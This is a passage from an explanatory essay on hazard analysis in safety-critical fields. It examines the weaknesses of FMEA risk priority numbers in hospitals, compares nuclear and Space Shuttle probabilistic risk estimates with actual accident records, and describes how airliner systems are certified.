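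The interval is now 18 months. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) kept the requirement but removed many others in an overhaul that took effect in January 2026. A separate rule requires hospitals to use the results. Until 2026, hospital leaders also had to give their governing body a yearly written report on everything they had done to improve safety, but the revised rule on those reports mentions only staffing.

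The Joint Commission does not require FMEA. Its guidance page *Risk Assessments* lists FMEA as one of several example methods, including root cause analysis, which hospitals normally use after something has gone wrong. Whatever the method, the assessment must rank the areas for improvement by priority "through a logical process", which in FMEA usually means multiplying scores.

### The risk priority number

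For each failure, the team agrees on three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how badly the failure could hurt the patient, occurrence is how often it is likely to happen, and detectability is how likely staff are to miss it before it does harm, so a high score means a failure that is hard to spot. The team then calculates a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

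The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers. The number of failures teams address varies a lot. Among 56 hospital studies that Shebl reviewed, one team addressed its top two failures and another its top 30, while others addressed every failure above a cut-off or above the average.

The scores are only ranks, so a failure with a severity of 4 is worse than one with a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, argue that multiplying such scores is mathematically invalid, and they take several examples from an engineering paper by Bowles. Suppose a mild, common failure scores 3 × 8 × 8 and a severe, rare one scores 8 × 3 × 8, with severity listed first. Both products are 192. If the team decides it underrated both severities by one point, the mild failure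 rises to 256 and the severe one only to 216, so the mild failure now ranks higher.

The steps on a scale can also be very uneven. On the one that Shebl and colleagues used, an occurrence score of 8 means about once a month and 9 means once every three or four days. Imagine that a team scores two failures like this:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | Times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
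| Late dose | 6 | 9 | 5 | 270 | about 100 |
| Mislabelled blood sample | 7 | 8 | 5 | 280 | 12 |

The mislabelled sample ranks first. That order is right only if one mislabelled sample does more than eight times as much harm as one late dose, but the team has said only that it is one step worse. If every step on every scale multiplied the risk by the same amount, *adding* the scores would give the right order. Multiplying them would still go wrong, because 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 2 even though 5 + 5 is less than 9 + 2.

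A sensible team will notice some of these reversals and override the calculated ranking. The team is then setting priorities by its own judgement, and the number adds little except the appearance of precision.

### Two teams and the same two antibiotics

In a study published in 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested whether different teams would identify the same failures and give them the same scores. They recruited 14 staff from two large London teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust and divided them into two teams of seven, mainly by when people could meet. Both teams analysed how the hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that nurses give into a vein. An overdose can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff have to monitor the drug's level in the patient's blood.

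The researchers tried to keep the conditions equal. Each team included a senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, although Team A also had a laboratory manager and Team B had four pharmacists. Both teams met four times for 90 minutes, with the same two facilitators and the same start and end points for the process. They drew similar maps of the process, from prescribing the drug to stopping it, but disagreed about what could go wrong and how much it mattered.

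| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures listed | 50 | 50 |
| Range of RPNs | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 |
| Total of all RPNs | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| RPN for a dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| RPN for giving the drug to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |
| Failures with an RPN of 168 or more | 3 | 34 |

Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the teams gave none of them the same RPN. Shebl reports the overlap as 17 per cent, dividing 17 by the 100 entries on the two lists. This understates the overlap, because two identical lists would score only 50 per cent. Each team found about a third of the failures the other found.

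The gap in total scores also looks worse than it is. A team that consistently gives scores 50% higher on all three scales gets RPNs more than three times as high, but its priorities stay the same. When Shebl left out detectability, the totals were much closer, at 1,238 and 2,056. The teams seem to have disagreed most about how likely their colleagues were to notice a mistake.

The teams agreed only weakly on the order of the failures, which matters more than the totals. Across the 17 shared failures, the rank correlation between the two sets of RPNs is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. Team A's top failures involved prescriptions, such as a doctor changing a dose without crossing out the old one, and test results that never reached the doctor. Team B's included late doses and drugs given at the wrong speed. A trust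 might therefore have redesigned its drug charts if it had convened only Team A, or bought infusion pumps if it had convened only Team B.

This comparison covered one pair of teams and one topic, so it is hard to know how typical the disagreement is. But the Joint Commission's rule requires one assessment per process, and a hospital that runs only one FMEA cannot tell whether another team would have disagreed.

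### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many failures neither team found. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Team B found 17 of Team A's 50 failures, or 34 per cent. If it also found 34 per cent of all the failures that exist, then its 50 failures are 34 per cent of the total:

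total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), which leaves an estimated 64 or so that both missed. The numbers are small, so chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. A standard approximation puts the total between about 100 and 185, and the number missed between about 20 and 100. Shebl also matched some single entries on one team's list to several on the other's. For example, Team B had three entries for a doctor failing to write the prescription, and Team A had one. Merging such entries lowers the estimate of missed failures to 58.

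The method assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find, but neither assumption is quite true. Some failures are obvious to everyone, and both teams knew the same guidelines, so they probably overlapped more than independent teams would, which biases the estimate downward. But a laboratory manager and a pharmacist look for failures in different places, which reduces the overlap and biases the estimate upward. Any failure that both teams found but described too differently for Shebl to match has the same effect.

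The method also assumes a fixed number of failures to find, but an analyst can split "wrong dose" into as many entries as she likes. The same problem arose when researchers compared STPA with FMEA by counting hazards. The figure of 64 is therefore very rough, but it suggests that even a hospital that used two teams and merged their lists would have missed many failures.

### Checking the lists against the hospital's records

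The 2012 study by Shebl and colleagues tested the two teams' work in four ways. To check whether the process maps were realistic, Shebl followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, and watched nurses prepare the drugs. The maps were largely realistic and included all the main steps.

The researchers also asked 56 other staff to comment on the results. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One had no complaints, one questioned the evidence for the scoring scales, and one pointed out that the two teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies. Three replies are too few to conclude much from.

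The most informative test compared the teams' lists with the trust's own incident reports. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs. Thirteen were of a kind the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route and seven were omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most commonly reported problem with these drugs.

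The teams had listed 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59 per cent. The capture-recapture estimate implies that they found 83 of 147 failures, or 56 per cent. The closeness of the two figures is probably partly coincidence, because one counts incidents and the other counts kinds of failure, and seven of the missed incidents were of the same kind. Matching incidents to the teams' lists also required judgement. Team B had listed doses given at the wrong time, which could include omitted doses if they are treated as very late. Team A had listed drugs given by the wrong route, but as an error in giving the drug, not in prescribing it. A more generous reader might count these as matches and conclude that the teams missed hardly anything. But a ward that tries to give doses on time may not do much to prevent omitted doses.

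The teams' scores did not match the incident records either. Staff who reported incidents described minor harm or none, while the teams mostly gave the same failures 5 to 7 out of 10 for severity. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but the staff expected them about once a year. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the staff had seen what actually happened.

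The teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency, however. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6 per cent of adverse events, and another in which staff reported only 1 per cent of prescribing errors. Records that incomplete are a poor check on how often something happens, but they are much better evidence that it happens at all, as with the seven omitted doses.

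Their fourth test was the mathematical one, which the RPN failed for the reasons already given.

Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, conclude that hospitals should not use FMEA's scores to set priorities. They find the method unreliable and very time-consuming. But they see value in having people from different professions map a process together, and they call for work on turning the maps into action plans.

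The evidence against the scores is stronger than the evidence for the mapping. The two teams' maps were similar and accurate, and most of the 21 NHS staff whose interviews Shebl analysed found FMEA useful, particularly for mapping a process and finding problems in it. A nurse and a laboratory manager who have each seen only half of a process probably learn something by mapping it together, but none of this shows that patients were safer afterwards.

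### Before and after

Counting errors or injuries before and after an FMEA would be the natural next step, but hospital teams have more often stopped after making changes or rescoring the process. In Shebl's review of 56 studies, 21 teams made changes without rescoring the process, ten made changes and then recalculated their risk priority numbers (RPNs), and another ten made recommendations without reporting whether the hospital adopted them.

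A lower risk priority number (RPN) on recalculation is weak evidence of an improvement. The people who designed the changes often do the rescoring, and they know the number is supposed to go down. RPNs can also differ widely between teams when nothing has changed. Teams A and B assessed the same wards and gave "wrong patient" RPNs of 12 and 168.

Counting actual errors would be better, but an unusually bad period before the FMEA or fuller reporting after it can distort the comparison, as can happen at a chemical plant. A stronger study would have observers check doses directly on wards that had done an FMEA and on similar wards that had not.

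Such a study would be manageable. If 5 per cent of antibiotic doses are late or missing, and the changes after an FMEA cut this to 4 per cent, a researcher would need about 6,700 doses in each group to detect the difference, with the same error risks as in the solvent tank calculation. A few busy wards would give that many doses within months. The real number would be higher, because mistakes cluster by ward and by nurse, but the study would still be far more practical than one that counts tank fires.

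In 2001, the Joint Commission imposed its requirement on all its hospitals at once. If it had started with a randomly chosen half, researchers could have compared them with the other half.

Recent reviews mostly describe how hospitals use FMEA. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, from January 2025, covers 163 articles, most of them prospective analyses and quality improvement projects. Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen (2025) reviewed 18 papers on children's hospital care in *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*. They write in their abstract that FMEA has been used effectively to improve safety, but they organised their analysis by the steps of the method, not by patient outcomes. The newest review, *Mapping Failure Mode and Effects Analysis and Other Prospective Risk Analysis Approaches* (November 2026), covers 14 studies on moving critically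 ill patients around a hospital. All three are scoping reviews, which describe what researchers have studied and do not normally assess whether a method works.

The RPN is still used despite criticism. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA, and describes the usual procedure as multiplying the three scores and acting on failures above a cut-off. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of FMEA by the staff of a children's department, who also used RPNs.

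### Thirteen safety cases in the NHS

Some British hospitals have also tried safety cases. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied what they describe as the first documented attempt to write them for clinical pathways, such as the steps in treating a patient with suspected sepsis. Nine NHS sites took part between 2011 and 2016 in a programme funded by the Health Foundation, a charity. The researchers carried out 143 interviews and read the 13 safety cases the teams produced.

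The teams used structured methods to look for hazards, and typically listed about 22. Many said they had learned new things about their own hospital, even after years of working there. They found the writing slow and difficult, and the results varied widely. With appendices, the documents ran from 14 to 360 pages.

Each safety case was supposed to include a claim about how safe the pathway now was and an explanation of how the team had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable. None of the 13 contained an unambiguous claim backed by a strong argument. No site explicitly discussed whether its risks were that low, and some just listed what the project had done.

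By the standards of other industries, these safety cases failed, but they may have been honest. One team reported 99 ways its pathway could fail, called the pathway's reliability lower than acceptable and said it needed a radical redesign. The teams were writing for their own hospital's senior managers, not a regulator. A company whose licence depended on the document would have had a strong reason to write something more reassuring.

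Most of the difficulty came after the teams had found the hazards. They could fix unclear responsibilities or poor communication, but not a shortage of staff or computer systems that could not exchange data. Where they lacked the power to do more, they often used training and new procedures, which Liberati and colleagues regard as weaker measures. Some teams used the safety case to put pressure on their board, but the board could not solve some of the problems either.

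Senior managers were divided. One said that a safety case would be easier to respond to than the usual safety data, while another could not see how it differed from the hospital's risk register. Several worried about fairness between risks, because a board that has been formally told a pathway is unsafe has to act, and the money may come from a ward where patients are already being hurt but nobody has written a safety case. One manager compared the usual approach to a council waiting for someone to die before paying for a pedestrian crossing.

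Liberati and colleagues could not properly assess whether the safety cases made patients safer, partly because the data on processes and outcomes were poor. Some sites claimed improvements, but statistical tests did not always support them. The study also provides little evidence about what would happen if hospitals needed a regulator's approval, because no site's permission to operate depended on its safety case.

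Safety cases are compulsory in one part of English healthcare, health IT. In *Changing the patient safety mindset*, Sujan and Habli (2023), who favour wider use of safety cases in healthcare, note that makers of health IT have had to submit them to the NHS since 2013. Researchers could therefore compare 13 years of safety cases with the incidents involving the same products.

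## Fault trees and predicted accident rates in nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear engineers calculate how often a reactor is expected to suffer core damage, meaning that its fuel overheats so badly that the radioactive material it releases could harm the public if it escaped. Unlike the scores from 1 to 10 that hospital teams give to failures, these probabilities can be checked against the accidents that happen. The first full calculation of this kind dates from 1975, and reactors have since run long enough to make the comparison.

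### From a power cut to a damaged core

An event tree starts with a mishap and branches on whether each safety system in turn works. For example, an imaginary reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel keeps producing heat, so pumps have to keep water flowing over it. Two diesel generators start up to power the pumps. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam takes over, with batteries to run its controls. Grid power has to return before the batteries run out, which takes a few hours.

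Suppose each diesel fails in 1 power cut in 50, the steam pump fails 1 time in 20, and the grid stays down too long 1 time in 10.

| After the power cut | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one diesel runs | 0.9996 | Safe |
| Both diesels fail, steam pump works, grid returns in time | 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.000342 | Safe |
| Both diesels fail, steam pump works, grid returns too late | 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.000038 | Core damage |
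| Both diesels fail, steam pump fails | 0.0004 × 0.05 = 0.00002 | Core damage |

The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.000058. Multiplying this by 0.05 power cuts a year gives 0.0000029 core damage events a year, or about one every 345,000 years.

The 0.0004 comes from a fault tree whose top event is "no diesel power". An AND gate joins the failures of the two diesels, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02. In a real PRA, each system has its own fault tree, which goes down to single valves and relays. The analyst draws further event trees for burst pipes, fires and other mishaps, then adds up the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists gives an example of 0.000038 per reactor-year, which it converts to one accident every 26,316 years.

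### A shared fuel tank

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the two diesels fail independently. Suppose they draw fuel from the same tank, and one diesel failure in ten is due to dirty fuel, which stops the other diesel too. With F for dirty fuel, and D₁ and D₂ for all other failures of the two diesels, the fault tree becomes:

no diesel power = (D₁ and D₂) or F

Allowing for common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables both components, raises the probability that both fail to 0.018 × 0.018 + 0.002, or about 0.0023, almost six times the earlier figure. The predicted rate of core damage rises from once in 345,000 years to once in 59,000.

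The shared tank also changes which improvements are worth making. If the diesels were independent, a third one would reduce the predicted frequency of core damage to once in 17 million years. With the shared tank, a third diesel would only reduce it from once in 59,000 years to once in 69,000, and a second tank would help far more.

Adding to the tree a flood that reaches the site once in 10,000 years and disables the diesels, batteries and electrical switchboards together raises the predicted frequency of core damage to about once in 8,500 years. The result then depends mainly on the analyst's estimate of how often such a flood occurs, and the local records may cover only a couple of centuries.

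The physicist Suvrat Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) uses the Fukushima power station in Japan to show the danger of assuming that failures are independent. The station had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami left only one working. A competent analyst would not assume independence, and PRAs have allowed for common causes since the 1970s, but the analyst has to think of a cause before including it.

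### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The earliest estimates were close to guesswork. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a disastrous accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". Raju cites a 1966 General Electric estimate that reached the same figure by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years and multiplying the three probabilities.

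The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They used event trees and fault trees to examine thousands of possible accidents, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years. American reactors of the kind they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt, so their record was little evidence for or against the estimate. The team conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much.

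A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC then announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

Raju compares calculations like this with the accident record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. A rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies 0.76 accidents over that time. Raju counts eight, about ten times as many: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima.

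Other studies count accidents differently and get different rates. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a paper on spacecraft and reactors, counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, gives a figure for American reactors alone. It also lists statistical estimates that other researchers published after Fukushima, which range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. The highest rate is for boiling water reactors with the same types of containment as Fukushima's.

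If a calculation implies m accidents, and accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing at least three is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2). For other numbers of accidents, the bracket has more or fewer terms. The last column below shows how likely each record would be if the 1975 estimate were correct for those reactors.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Implied by 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
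| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All commercial reactors | 15,247 | 0.76 | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, Fukushima as one | 15,247 | 0.76 | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| The three famous accidents | about 15,000 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 in 25 |
| US water-cooled reactors | about 3,840 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| Reactors with Fukushima-type containments | about 1,900 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 in 7,500 |

The first row overstates the evidence against the estimate. Raju has a good reason to count Fukushima as three accidents, since all three reactors contribute to the reactor-years. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they aren't independent events. The last row has the same problem. More seriously, someone chose that group of reactors because three of them had melted down.

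The American row is the fairest test of the study, which covered only American water-cooled reactors and was never meant to describe Chernobyl. The study implied a fifth of an accident and one occurred. That is a poor result, but if the study's rate were right, there would still have been a one in six chance of it. The worldwide results are much harder to explain by chance, though they include reactors the study did not analyse. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real risk at the time was 4 to 10 times the study's figure.

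The record has improved since 2012, with roughly 400 reactors running and no further core melt. Total operating experience has now passed 20,000 reactor-years, in which one accident would be expected at the 1975 rate.

### Old reactors and new estimates

Raju mainly criticizes the much lower figures that manufacturers now give for new designs. The French company Areva calculated 7.08 core damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years for its EPR, and the American company Westinghouse calculated 5.09 for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear power company gave a figure of 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. A former chairman of the Indian Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity".

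Raju calculates that the eight accidents on record allow one to reject a rate of 1 in 10 million with 99.9999999999999999999996 per cent confidence. This holds for the reactors that produced the record, but no EPR or AP1000 had started up by the end of 2012, so the calculation uses accidents at old reactors to judge claims about new ones. Raju tries to address this by letting safety improve over time and vary between regions, and still finds the claims virtually impossible to reconcile with the record. This makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole ever had an accident rate that low, but it can't rule out that a new design is much safer than its predecessors.

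By the rule of three, confirming Westinghouse's figure from experience would take nearly six million reactor-years without an accident.

According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC's reply to critics is that world averages wrongly treat all reactors as interchangeable. Plants differ in design, in how their owners run them and in the floods and earthquakes they face, and many have changed a great deal since Three Mile Island. In recent PRAs covering 61 American reactors, the calculated core damage frequency ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. The median was 1 in 20,000, the same as in 1975. The match is partly coincidence, because the 1975 total left out fires and earthquakes.

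This is a good argument against using the world average for a particular plant. But if every plant is unique and keeps changing, no accident record could ever show that a calculated total was wrong, so none can support it either. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap between the record and the calculations can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

They also say that PRA results are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and that readers should remember this when they see several significant digits. In 1990, the NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000. The manufacturers' figures are far below that, and Areva and Westinghouse give theirs to three digits.

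### Asking several teams

Two hospital teams scored the same drug errors very differently. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre set up similar tests for nuclear analysts. In one, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams worked on the same problems about the backup system that supplies water to the steam generators at the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. In another, fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed human error, according to Poucet (1988) in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*. Two more exercises covered the reliability of whole systems and the sequences of events in an accident.

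The organisers wanted to measure the uncertainty in such analyses and eventually to agree on common procedures. A common procedure should bring the ten teams' estimates closer together, which is useful to a regulator comparing two plants. But it doesn't make the estimates correct, because any hazard the procedure omits, such as a flood, will be missing from all of them.

Since 2013 Japan has required nuclear operators to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment every five years. The core damage frequencies they report for restarted pressurized water reactors are mostly between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, substantially lower than those for comparable plants abroad. Differences in the risk models may explain this gap as much as differences in the reactors do.

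### The Space Shuttle

The estimates for the Space Shuttle were much further apart. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

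Even for the shuttle's main engines alone, estimates of the chance of failure varied widely. NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer at 1 or 2 in 100.

The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree. Jones (2018) writes in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* that NASA used mathematical risk analysis in the Apollo programme, gave it up because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it. Jones, who works at NASA, blames that decision for both shuttle disasters. Evidence was also available from a safety officer who had gone through nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger, and found that 121 had failed.

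In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues collect other estimates made over the years. NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied in 135 flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins company, 1982, by engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
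| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| NASA's first limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Full PRAs after Columbia, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. We can't conclude much else from the record, because two losses would be unsurprising if the true risk was 1 in 100 and quite possible if it was 1 in 35 or 1 in 234. The estimate in the last row looks the most accurate, but it was made by people who already knew about both accidents.

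Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final probabilistic risk assessment and 30 years of experience to estimate the shuttle's risk at earlier stages. The calculated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and barely fell over the first 25. It fell substantially only after the two accidents revealed its causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external fuel tank, more foam broke off and hit the shuttle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80 per cent.

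These figures may be too high, because a model built after two disasters may give too much weight to what caused them. If the risk really was 1 in 12, NASA had only about a one-in-eight chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, which is possible but unlikely.

Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate the risk that a good PRA would have predicted just before Challenger. They removed what the accidents had taught NASA and found that the PRA would have put the risk at about a fifth of its real level. Engineers already knew that the rubber seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle, but they had underestimated both dangers. A fault tree would probably have included the seals but given their failure too low a probability.

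Human error is another common omission. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, argue that the Shuttle PRAs of the 1990s were too optimistic largely because they neglected human causes. They describe a 1999 Titan launch that left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a zero instead of a one in the flight software. The checkers missed the error, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not pursue it. An estimate based only on failure rates for parts such as valves and pumps would not account for this kind of accident.

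Still, a fivefold error is small by the standards of the time, when the managers' estimate was off by a factor of nearly 10,000. If the real risk was 1 in 10 or 12, a good PRA would have given about 1 in 50 or 60. That is a bad estimate, but it might have stopped NASA from treating the Shuttle as routine transport.

### What the search turned up

The Reactor Safety Study has proved more accurate about reactors' weak points than about their total accident rate. In the early 1970s, reactor designers concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. According to Siu and colleagues, the study showed that smaller leaks could matter more. It also drew attention to human error, common-cause failures and backup equipment that plants did not class as safety equipment.

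In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the reactor slowly lost its cooling water. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had described this general kind of accident more than three years earlier, although Benjamin and colleagues point out that its calculations did not include the inadequate control room instruments that misled the operators. The study had still directed attention to the right area, but the work that should have followed failed to prevent the accident.

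Later studies showed how dangerous a complete loss of electrical power could be, and how much fires, floods and earthquakes contributed to the risk. They also found that the worst weaknesses differed from plant to plant, so a general rule would tend to miss them. Siu and colleagues write that companies and regulators made major changes as a result, often without waiting for an accident.

The list of possible accidents has kept growing, though. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led analysts to develop detailed fire models, which the Reactor Safety Study had lacked. French analysts later found that a reactor could be about as dangerous when shut down as at full power. Studies after 1975 also found that leaking pump seals could lead to core damage. Each discovery made plants safer if someone acted on it, but also meant that earlier estimates of total risk were incomplete.

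The failure rates of individual components in the trees have been more accurate than the predicted accident totals. When the NRC checked component failure rates against operating experience, they were generally consistent with those used in PRAs. The same was true of whole safety systems in four of the five types it compared. Components such as pumps fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured, so errors in the totals are more likely to come from accidents missing from the trees, failures with shared causes and human behaviour than from component failure rates.

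This makes a PRA more useful for comparing two options than for estimating how safe a plant is. In the diesel example, a second fuel tank is better than a third diesel whether power cuts come every 20 years or every 10, because the error affects both options equally. The NRC relies on such comparisons when a company asks to change its plant. They can still be misleading if the PRA leaves out a type of accident. If nobody has thought of the flood, the new fuel tank may go in the same basement as the old one, where the flood could disable both.

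### Near misses as a test

Core melts are too rare to show whether all these changes worked, but near misses, or precursors, are more common. The NRC has a programme, required by Congress, that ranks precursors by how close they came to core damage. Suppose the imaginary reactor loses grid power while one of its diesels is under repair, but the other diesel starts and prevents any damage. To rate the event, the analyst takes the actual failures as given and calculates the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. The second diesel had a 0.02 chance of failing. If it had failed, there was a 0.145 chance that problems with the steam pump or the grid would have led to core damage. Multiplying the two gives a core damage probability of 0.0029, or about 1 in 345.

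Adding up such probabilities over many plants gives another estimate of accident frequency. A 2012 estimate by Gallucci, cited by Siu and colleagues, combined American precursors with six actual accidents and came to about 1 in 10,000 a year for inland American reactors. This method uses far more events than a count of meltdowns does. But analysts rate the precursors with the same models they use to calculate core damage, so a serious near miss can look harmless if the model leaves out the accident it could have led to.

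A fall in precursors after plants acted on their PRAs would be the best available evidence that PRAs prevent accidents. Siu and colleagues instead cite a fall in *calculated* risk, from about one core damage accident per century for a fleet of 100 American reactors in the mid-1990s to one every two centuries in recent PRAs. They attribute this partly to changes in the plants and partly to better models, but only the changes in the plants reduce the actual risk. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also uses calculated frequencies to show that newer designs are safer than older ones, which assumes that the calculations are sound.

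Even good precursor data would not show whether hazard analysis caused an improvement, because the accident at Three Mile Island also led to better training and stricter rules. The NRC had a chance to separate these effects in 1988, when it asked operators to examine the country's nuclear plants for weaknesses. But it asked all of them at once, as the Joint Commission did with hospitals, which left no unexamined plants for comparison.

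## Airliner certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Large jets test hazard analysis over much more operating time than reactors or spacecraft can. They flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and US rules on assessing the safety of their systems date from 1970. Flying is now extremely safe, but it is hard to say how much hazard analysis has contributed. In 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because of a function whose hazards Boeing had formally assessed.

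### What a manufacturer has to show

Certification of an aircraft's systems starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing down on the runway, and ask what would happen if each function failed or worked wrongly. They then put each failure into a severity class, which determines how rare it has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives these limits:

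| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

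For the two worst classes, the manufacturer normally has to do a detailed analysis, usually with FMEA and fault trees. The arithmetic is the same as for a reactor's diesels. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed, the main system must fail less than once in a million hours to keep the chance of losing both below one in a billion per hour.

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. This is a conservative design rule that doesn't depend on probability estimates.

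The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation that European regulators describe in their guidance. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs were to do no worse, so their systems could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion hours. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

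### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

The large jets in Boeing's count have together flown fewer than two billion hours since 1959, well short of the three billion failure-free hours that the rule of three requires. At the 2025 rate, the world's fleet would need 38 years to fly three billion hours.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini explained why this is a particular problem for software. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails and use the result in a fault tree. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails under conditions that its designers got wrong, and a tester can't know how many of those remain. They calculated that a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only about a one-half chance of running for another 10,000, if there is no other reason to trust it. They also found that other evidence,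 such as good development practice and mathematical proof, couldn't justify a figure anywhere near one in a billion.

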